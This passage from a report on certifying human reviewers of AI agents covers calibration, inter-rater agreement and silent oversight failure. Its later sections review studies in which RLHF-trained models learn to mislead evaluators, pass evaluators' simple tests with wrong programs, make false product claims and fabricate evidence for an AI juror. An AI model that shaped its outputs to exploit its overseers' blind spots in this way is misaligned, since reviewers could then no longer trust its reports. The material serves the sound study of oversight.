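Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one task, analysts judged whether statements comparing the populations of two cities were true. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Before the course, analysts were underconfident about the statements and overconfident about the ranges.

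Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final average was near zero because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. After the course, the analysts were better calibrated on the ranges, though still overconfident, and even more underconfident on the statements than before. An analyst's improvement on one task also didn't predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general but didn't make them better at judging when they were right.

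The same doubt applies to a more optimistic result from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Participants judged which of two images was brighter, completing 2,160 trials over eight training sessions. Those given feedback on their confidence became better calibrated than those given feedback on their performance, and the gain carried over to a memory task.

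Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the gain appeared abruptly when training began and did not grow afterwards. They suspected that the confidence scale explained the gain. Participants would use its lowest level for a guess, which is right half the time, but the training rewards treated that level as certainty of being wrong, so participants could score better simply by reporting higher confidence. When they kept the scale and rewards consistent throughout, Rouy and colleagues found moderate evidence that training had no effect, although they tested only 18 people.

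Other results also depend on the type of feedback. In Sieck and Arkes's first two experiments, telling people the right answers or showing them their calibration failed to reduce overconfidence, but enhanced calibration feedback reduced it in a third. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, feedback did not improve the overall calibration of 69 doctors in training, and those who received it were more underconfident about cases they had diagnosed correctly.

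There is little evidence on how long any gain lasts. Kelly and Mandel usually retested analysts about a day after the course. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* had the longest follow-up, with 153 business students forecasting American football results over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, which suggests some of the benefit lasted and carried over to a new subject.

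A bias in confidence can also carry over from one task to another. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, manipulating the feedback people received on one visual task changed their confidence on a different task but not their accuracy. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, found that people who were well calibrated on general knowledge also tended to be well calibrated about what they had witnessed. A general-knowledge calibration test could therefore help the company choose candidates, but it would still have to test them on its own reports.

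### How AI advice changes confidence

People who use an AI model for a task often overestimate how well they did, but they may do the same without one. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from a law school entrance exam. In their second study, people using ChatGPT scored 13.3 on average and thought they had scored 17.1. People without it scored 9.7 and thought they had scored 13.6. ChatGPT improved scores, but both groups overestimated theirs by just under four points.

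Confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones in either group. The average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an AUC of 0.62 who used two confidence levels would have about eight mistakes left after escalating 40 items, which is fewer than Nora's 12 but many more than Omar's three.

Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37% right on their own. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 50%, but their confidence hardly changed. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy was about the same, at 49%. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelling news articles became more confident after AI advice, but their agreement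 with the reference labels rose only from 47% to about 50%.

The effect of AI help depends on the task and the kind of help. In Cohen and colleagues' study of written logic problems, people who saw an AI explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The explanation group also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice made people more accurate and did not weaken the link between their self-confidence and their accuracy.

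Cheatle and Banks (2026) found in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* that people working on diagnostic problems were best calibrated without help. Support with judgement alone made them overconfident, while support with both memory and judgement made them underconfident. Adding a new feature to a reviewer's AI assistant could therefore shift the reviewer's confidence in either direction, so the company would have to repeat the test.

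The timing of help may also affect calibration. Across eight experiments with 2,440 people, *Harder Than You Think* found that people were better calibrated when outside help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. The company could ask reviewers to record a verdict and their confidence before they open the AI assistant.

### Material built to persuade

The main limit of any calibration test is that a reviewer who is well calibrated on familiar material may not be on material built to persuade. For example, a reviewer may have learned that short, tidy evidence is usually sound, but an agent optimizing for approval can supply such evidence for a false report.

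*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* suggests how this could happen. When the AI's advice was right, people were 63% confident on average and 53% accurate. When the advice was wrong but the AI expressed high confidence, people were still 63% confident but only 40% accurate. When the advice was wrong and the AI expressed low confidence, people's confidence fell to 56%. The scenarios may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the AI's expressed confidence caused the difference. In the debate experiments described earlier, people who questioned a single model arguing for an assigned answer also became more confident but no more accurate.

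People sometimes sense that advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, cites two studies in which incorrect AI advice lowered users' confidence in their decisions and one in which it didn't. The systems in such studies make ordinary mistakes, but an agent trained on reviewers' approval might learn which mistakes leave reviewers confident.

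Even a small shift in confidence could undermine escalation. Suppose persuasive evidence makes Omar sure of 10 of the 17 mistakes he had been unsure about. He still gets 80 of 100 items right, but his "95%" verdicts are right only 81% of the time. He escalates 30 items instead of 40, which leaves 13 mistakes instead of three.

The test should therefore include flawed items that are defended persuasively, as the assisted test does, and the examiner should score confidence on them separately. If a candidate's confident verdicts are much less accurate on those items, the company shouldn't use their confidence to decide what to escalate. It could instead escalate the kinds of evidence the candidate did badly on, however sure they feel.

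## What agreement between raters shows and what it does not

The tests described so far need items with known answers. When examiners don't have any, they often give several people the same items and measure how often their verdicts match. Researchers call this agreement inter-rater reliability.

### Three measures

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither person looks at the items. Two people who each pass 95% of items at random will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

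Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa suits two people who sort the same items into categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each verdict.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with expected disagreement calculated from all raters' pooled verdicts. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and when verdicts are on a scale it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used it to measure agreement among ten physicians who marked AI answers to medical exam questions, because some ratings were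 missing. When the physicians rated how hard each question was, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between "easy" and "medium".

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for kappa and notes that many texts set it at 0.80. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.67 as acceptable and 0.80 as good. None of these thresholds comes from a protocol's error targets, so meeting one doesn't mean a reviewer is good enough for the company.

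### Why kappa depends on how common each verdict is

Suppose two reviewers are each right on 90% of flawed items and 90% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of items, whatever share of the items is flawed. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are flawed but 0.25 if 5% are, although their accuracy is the same in both cases. At 5%, both reviewers pass most items, so the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 76%, which leaves less room to do better than chance.

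In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01. The study attributes the low kappa to imbalanced scores, since over 90% of the conversations got the top score. But a low kappa can also mean that the verdicts give no evidence that the raters can recognise the same flaw. For example, if two reviewers each flag three of 200 items, and never the same one, they agree on 97% of items with a kappa of −0.02.

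PABAK, an adjusted version of kappa, removes the dependence on prevalence by doubling the proportion of items on which the reviewers agree and subtracting 1. It would give these two reviewers 0.94, which hides the problem. It's safer to report how many items both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither flagged, and to compare kappas only between tests with a similar mix of items.

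### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two of the company's reviewers check the same 200 items, of which 20 are bad. Both flag the same 8 bad items and miss the other 12. Each also wrongly flags 2 good items, but not the same 2.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 8 | 2 |
| First reviewer passes | 2 | 188 |

They agree on 196 items, or 98%. Each flags 5% of items, so chance agreement is 90.5%, and

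kappa = (0.98 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.79.

Alpha is also 0.79, which is high by the common rules of thumb, but each reviewer catches only 40% of the bad items, and the company needs at least 85.5%. The 12 bad items they both missed are among the 188 that both passed, and nothing in the table distinguishes them from the 176 good ones.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out that two people who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. High agreement may simply reflect the raters' shared rules of thumb, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) warns about labels in education research.

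Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a check has one right result and two reviewers differ, at least one must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. The company's pass mark of 0.974 allows each reviewer to get up to 2.6% of checks wrong, so two qualified reviewers should disagree on no more than 5.2% of checks in the long run. If they disagree on 12%, at least one of them has an error rate of 6% or more, though we can't tell which. A low disagreement rate would not show that either reviewer is right.

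Two groups of raters can each be consistent and still measure different things. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries by three experts and five online workers. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the workers. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.04 for coherence and at most 0.07 for any of the four qualities they rated. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written the summary, whereas the workers' scores depended more on which article it summarised. Narayanan doesn't conclude that either group was right.

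Those experts rated in two rounds, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they saw one another's scores. They may have corrected real mistakes, or they may have conformed. Hagendorff and Fabi raise the same doubt about a 2020 study in which researchers agreed on 73% of judgements of summaries, and on 95% after discussion. The company should therefore measure agreement on verdicts that reviewers give before they talk to each other.

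### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With three or more raters, it's possible to go further than counting matches. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their application was patient records, for which several doctors may report different facts about the same patient. For the company's checks, the method would go like this:

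1. Guess the answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the answer key. Estimate what share of items are flawed, how often each reviewer catches a flawed item and how often they flag a sound one.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed. A verdict from a reviewer who is usually right now counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

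The result can contradict the majority. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items are flawed. Two reviewers catch 75% and 65% of flawed items, but they also flag 40% and 30% of sound ones. A third catches 90% of flawed items and flags 20% of sound ones. If the first two flag an item and the third passes it, the probability that it is flawed is only 11%, because the first two often flag sound items and the third rarely misses a flaw.

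The method needs at least three reviewers. Three reviewers can give eight combinations of verdicts on an item. The shares of those combinations add up to one, so only seven are independent, which matches the number of unknowns: three catch rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of flawed items. Two reviewers would give three independent shares for five unknowns. We also have to assume that most reviewers do better than chance, because otherwise the same data would fit equally well with "flawed" and "sound" swapped.

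The count of seven unknowns relies on a stronger assumption, that errors are independent given the truth. Among bad items, for example, one reviewer's miss must not make another's more likely. Shared blind spots violate this. Suppose a third reviewer joins the two in the example, catches the same 8 bad items, misses the same 12, and wrongly flags 2 more good ones. The majority flags 8 items, so the method first guesses that only those 8 are bad. Every reviewer flagged all 8, so it estimates each reviewer's catch rate at 100%. The next round of calculation doesn't change these estimates, so the method settles on 100% when the true rate is 40%.

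Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests for a disease that no test identifies perfectly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the tests' errors are often not independent, because the tests work in similar ways or all miss mild cases. Reviewers who learned the job from the same colleague may make the same mistakes, as tests that measure the same chemical can.

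Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to their models, but Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then be too limited to give a unique answer. Adding reviewers provides more information about errors that only some of them share. It cannot reveal a flaw that all of them miss, because they judge the flawed item as they would a sound one. Items with known answers can reveal that reviewers miss a type of flaw, provided some of the items contain it.

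The method is still useful for finding a careless or biased reviewer when few correct answers are known. In simulations of diagnostic tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. By the same reasoning, the company shouldn't use its most senior reviewer's verdicts as the answer key.

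### How much a panel adds

A protocol may rely on the majority verdict of a panel. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all err on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single rater.

A panel's majority vote can even be less accurate than its members. Over 100 items, these three raters make 60 mistakes in total, so their average accuracy is 80%. If exactly two of them err on each of 30 items, the majority is wrong on all 30 and its accuracy is only 70%.

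Raters on real panels probably share some errors and make others independently. Suppose 10% of items fool every rater, and independent errors on the rest bring each rater's overall accuracy down to 80%. A panel of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which some shared cause makes members more likely to be wrong than right.

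Researchers often express the loss as an effective panel size,

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Recent estimates come from AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three more advanced models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, about 50 times as many as independent errors would produce at most.

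The effective size describes how much a panel's average varies, but it doesn't predict how often the panel's majority is right. On one benchmark, the majority of the three advanced models was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of eleven had a larger effective size (3.8) but a majority that was right 91.5% of the time. People may also share fewer errors than AI models do, or different ones, although the fingerprint examiners described earlier did share some.

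If the company wants to rely on a panel, it can test the panel as a single overseer. All three members judge the same 20 flawed items separately, and the examiner marks only the majority verdict. A perfect score supports a catch rate of at least 0.855 for the panel, whether or not its members' errors are independent. The certificate would cover only that panel, so replacing a member would require a new test.

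### How often people agree about AI outputs

Agreement between raters in figures from 2025 and 2026 ranges from almost perfect to very low. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, people with relevant expertise judged whether outputs met specific factual, quantitative and structural requirements. The table compares these raters with the physicians and psychiatrists already mentioned, the physicians whose judgements Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, and the occupational experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study.

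| Study | What people judged | Identical verdicts | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Specific pass-or-fail requirements | 99.8% | 0.996 (a kappa for several raters) |
| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of medical exam answers | 84.1% | 0.61 (kappa) |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether health answers met a criterion | 77.5% of cases | About 0.37 (kappa, calculated from the 77% pass rate) |
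| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work was better | 71% | Not given |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of mental health replies | Not given | 0.15 (alpha) |

Raters agreed most when their task was most specific. The ten physicians who agreed fairly well on whether an answer was correct had an alpha of only 0.21 on how difficult the question was. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to rank the raters themselves. For example, Philipp and colleagues showed physicians a reference answer, which probably raised agreement and could have led the physicians to repeat any mistake in it.

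Agreement rates also depend on whether a rater is compared with another individual or with a consensus. On average, two of these physicians agreed with each other 84.1% of the time, but one physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine 88.3% of the time. An examiner who compared a candidate's agreement with a consensus to the rate for pairs of experts would overrate the candidate.

### When the standard itself is in dispute

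Raters sometimes disagree about standards rather than facts. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The psychiatrists' agreement on whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits was worse than chance (alpha = −0.20). The third psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 96% of the replies that the first gave 4. Interviews showed that the third wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the first was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

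Jafari and colleagues argue for keeping such disagreement as information. Averaging one psychiatrist's 2 with another's 4 produces a 3 that neither would give, and a model trained on that score would learn a standard that no expert holds. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, so averaging would hide disagreement where mistakes could do the most harm. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a study of how people check one another's labels, also found stable patterns behind disagreement. Some people were consistently stricter, and certain pairs consistently agreed or clashed.

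The Dawid and Skene method would handle these cases badly because it assumes that every item has one true answer. When *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to ratings of whether conversations were safe, the method treated raters with a legitimate minority view as incompetent.

There is also a good case for counting much disagreement as error. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. We would expect more disagreement in those cases if legitimate differences of medical opinion caused most of it. Better information might therefore remove some disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of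 the variation.

People also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Someone who reverses a verdict without new information is probably not expressing a considered value. An examiner can check for this by repeating some items weeks later, but also has to ask for reasons, because a rater who gives the same verdict twice may be repeating a mistake.

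Certification depends heavily on who has the authority to set the standard. Suppose one reviewer passes a check if a slowdown appears in three of five repeated measurements, and another requires all five. Neither has misread the evidence. Once the company writes "four of five" into the procedure, a reviewer who applies a different rule is making an error under that protocol, even if their own rule is reasonable. The psychiatrists' dispute is harder because a written rule would tell raters what to do but leave open what is best for patients. Someone still has to choose a rule for overseers to apply, and if the experts' ratings are simply averaged, nobody has to defend the choice.

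Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight protocols assume one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts however finely a protocol divides the work. The company can separate such parts from the rest. For example, a reviewer's certificate can cover whether a change caused a slowdown, because that is a question of fact. But whether the slowdown justifies undoing the change depends on how the company weighs speed against the change's benefits, so the reviewer can pass that question to whoever is responsible for the decision, along with the reasons on each side.

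## How a certified overseer can fail unnoticed

A reviewer's reliability can fall after certification, even if the company tested the reviewer properly and the certificate covers only questions of fact. In a silent failure, the overseer no longer meets the protocol's assumption, but the ordinary records look normal.

### Why the records look normal

A reviewer who makes a mistake may reject sound evidence or accept flawed evidence. The company tends to discover wrong rejections because it reinvestigates rejected reports, but nobody reinvestigates accepted ones. Skimming probably also causes more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, since a hurried reader is more likely to overlook a mismatch than to imagine one.

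Take the extreme case, in which every badly executed check passes. The reviewer then accepts every true report, which is 95% of the total, and accepts a false one with probability (1 − 0.8c)⁴ if the agent's evidence is as hard to fault as the false-pass bound allows. So

acceptance rate = 0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.8c)⁴.

With c = 0.98, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0022, or 95.0%. With c = 0.70, it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0375, or 95.2%. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 reports.

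| | c = 0.98 | c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 950 | 950 |
| True reports rejected | 0 | 0 |
| False reports accepted | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| False reports rejected | 49.9 | 48.1 |

The 17-fold increase in false acceptances calculated earlier therefore raises the acceptance rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The company would need about 93,000 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 reports a week, that would take 36 years, during which the reviewer would accept about 174 false reports instead of 10.

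Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the share of the agent's reports that are false stays at exactly 5%. If the agent improved slightly and that share fell to 4.8%, a reviewer at 0.98 would produce almost the same acceptance rate as the one at 0.70.

How quickly the company notices depends on whether badly executed checks pass or fail. If they always failed, the same fall in reliability would cut the acceptance rate from 88% to 23%, and the company would notice within a dozen reports.

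The protocol's evidence value doesn't reveal the failure either, because the company fixes c before each review. Four passed checks would produce a value of 459, far above the threshold of 100, but at the reviewer's true reliability the value would be only 27.

Records of individual checks give a better clue, which is the share of rejected reports that fail at the first check. This share falls from about 79% when c = 0.98 to 58% when c = 0.70, because more false reports survive until a later check. About 30 rejections, or 600 reports, would be enough to notice the change. But this works only if slips occur independently on each check. If a reviewer sometimes trusts a whole report and passes it on all four checks, the share stays the same.

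### Why complaints may not reveal it

The company may not hear a complaint when a false report causes trouble. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Something went wrong in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Current models failed less often when they answered a sample of the same messages, but the labelling did not predict a user reaction to most of their failures.

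Most of these users sent only one message, so they had little chance to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The users also weren't trained reviewers, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would miss an error. They still suggest that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Errors can get past several professionals in turn. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court issued an order that relied on them, which an appeal court later vacated. Peer reviewers have also missed fabricated references in papers accepted at leading conferences. We know about these failures because someone eventually looked up the sources, and we don't know how many others remain undetected.

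### When the AI gets worse and people don't notice

An overseer's work can deteriorate even if their skill doesn't. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 doctors and final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with the help of an AI recommendation for each sound.

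The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half had to classify the sound and state their confidence first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which aims to make people think for themselves before they see advice.

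Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided judgements of the group that answered first did not become significantly less accurate, so the sounds hadn't become harder and these participants hadn't lost the ability to classify them. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported the AI's decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

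Judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a right one. Because each question had only two possible answers, anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have got every question right by choosing the opposite answer.

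Participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell during the experiment, although their accuracy didn't. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI because they had heard it was 96% accurate.

A certificate based on unaided skill would have seemed valid throughout this experiment, because unaided skill held steady. But it wouldn't have covered the actual task, which was to classify sounds with advice from an AI. Testing people with the AI would have been better, but a certificate from the first block would still have been out of date by the fourth. If the company's reviewers use an AI assistant, their certificates therefore have to name the assistant and its version.

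The study has several limits:

- Final-year students made up 37.5% of participants, and 46% of the whole group reported no professional experience. Controlling for work experience didn't change the results, but the sample was small.
- Every participant got the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the decline.
- The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched sounds and pictures, so we can't tell how much each contributed.
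- Participants worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, without a patient to examine. Real malfunctions may also be subtler or come and go.

### Automation bias and missing feedback

Schlicker and colleagues name automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself, as one possible cause. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots also showed this bias. They missed problems that the automation missed or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates around 55% even when the information they needed to catch the mistake was available.

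People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they seem to need feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI model. The model always argued for the right answer for some participants and always for the wrong one for others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Reliance on the AI tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

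Students in a trial run answered only 47% of the two-option questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. A specialist might do better. Still, the company's reviewer is more like the group without feedback, because a reviewer who accepts a false report rarely finds out.

### Training against the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the agent's errors don't depend on who checks them. Training on human approval can make them depend on the checker, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. As with debate judges, this training removes the errors that people catch and can reinforce those they consistently miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a person who later reviews the trained agent's work is likely to share the weaknesses of the judges used in training, and so miss the remaining errors.

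Human researchers also want approval, and their work contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the pressure to win approval is stronger for AI agents. They add that agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. They don't measure any of these effects.

Training away the errors that reviewers catch can by itself lower the share they catch afterwards, even if their abilities don't change. Suppose a hypothetical agent makes 100 errors before training. Reviewers catch 95% of one kind, which accounts for 90 of the errors, and 40% of another kind, which accounts for the other ten, so they catch 89.5% overall. If training reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, 4.5 errors of the first kind and 6 of the second remain. Reviewers then catch only 64% of the agent's errors.

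In this example, training is still worthwhile. Although the certificate is wrong, the company is safer because reviewers miss fewer than four errors after training, compared with more than ten before. Whether this holds in practice depends on whether training only removes the errors people notice or also makes the remaining ones more convincing.

### Evidence that wrong answers become more convincing

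*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test with people. It trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards outputs people are likely to approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after training.

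| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

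The programming results show how a model can adapt to a check. Evaluators usually tested a program on a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the collection. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

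The company's agent may learn to produce evidence on which the reviewer makes mistakes more often. This would affect the measured value of c, but a valid false-pass bound holds whatever the agent learns.

Later experiments had similar results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people choose products with the help of one of two chatbots. Both chatbots had learned from ratings by a language model standing in for human raters. The first chatbot's ratings were given right after a conversation, and the second's were given after a simulated outcome. People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But once they learned whether the product met their needs, 64% of those advised by the first chatbot regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

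*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what such a chatbot claims. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, RLHF raised the share of answers in which it claimed the product had the feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Tests of the model's internal estimates suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts, but its claims no longer followed them.

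*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with people, with 76,977 participants and 19 models. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Participants were forming political opinions, not checking claims against a log, so the study is evidence about how these methods affect a model but not about how often a reviewer makes mistakes.

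The newest of these experiments had no human participants. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases, rewarding them for how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors' fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

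One finding complicates the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, at least for another version of the model that examined them separately. The AI juror presumably accepted obvious fabrications, so training did not push the prosecutors towards subtler ones. Training seems to produce whatever deception a particular judge accepts, whether careful or crude. An agent trained against an AI judge may therefore make different errors from one trained against people.

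### Why an old test stops being valid

A test built from one model's errors measures how well a reviewer catches those errors. In the programming experiment, evaluators would have caught about 70% of the wrong programs on a test based on the model before training, but they caught only 52% of the trained model's wrong programs.

Suppose the company certified a reviewer as 0.855 reliable on flawed evidence, the lowest value that meets its false-acceptance target. A new version of the agent then raises the reviewer's miss rate by the same factor as in that experiment, about 1.6. The reviewer's reliability falls to 0.765, and the bound on accepting a false report rises from 1% to 2.3%. If the company repeated the old test, the reviewer could still get the original score.

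The mix of errors can change too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and AI models have more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication. If a new agent fabricates less but omits more premises, a reviewer certified mainly on fabrications will do worse than the certificate implies. An AI checker might not make up for this. The models in the study caught 31% of omissions when told only to look for errors, and 79% when given a description of the types of error to look for. They wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments in both cases.

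Planting fresh errors may not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. The detector is software, so this isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent told to argue for a false conclusion makes the same mistakes as one that has learned which conclusions people accept.

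### Disuse

Reviewers may also lose skill because the AI now does the work that used to keep them in practice. If the company's engineers no longer investigate faults themselves, they may gradually forget what a misleading measurement looks like.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that flags polyps. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

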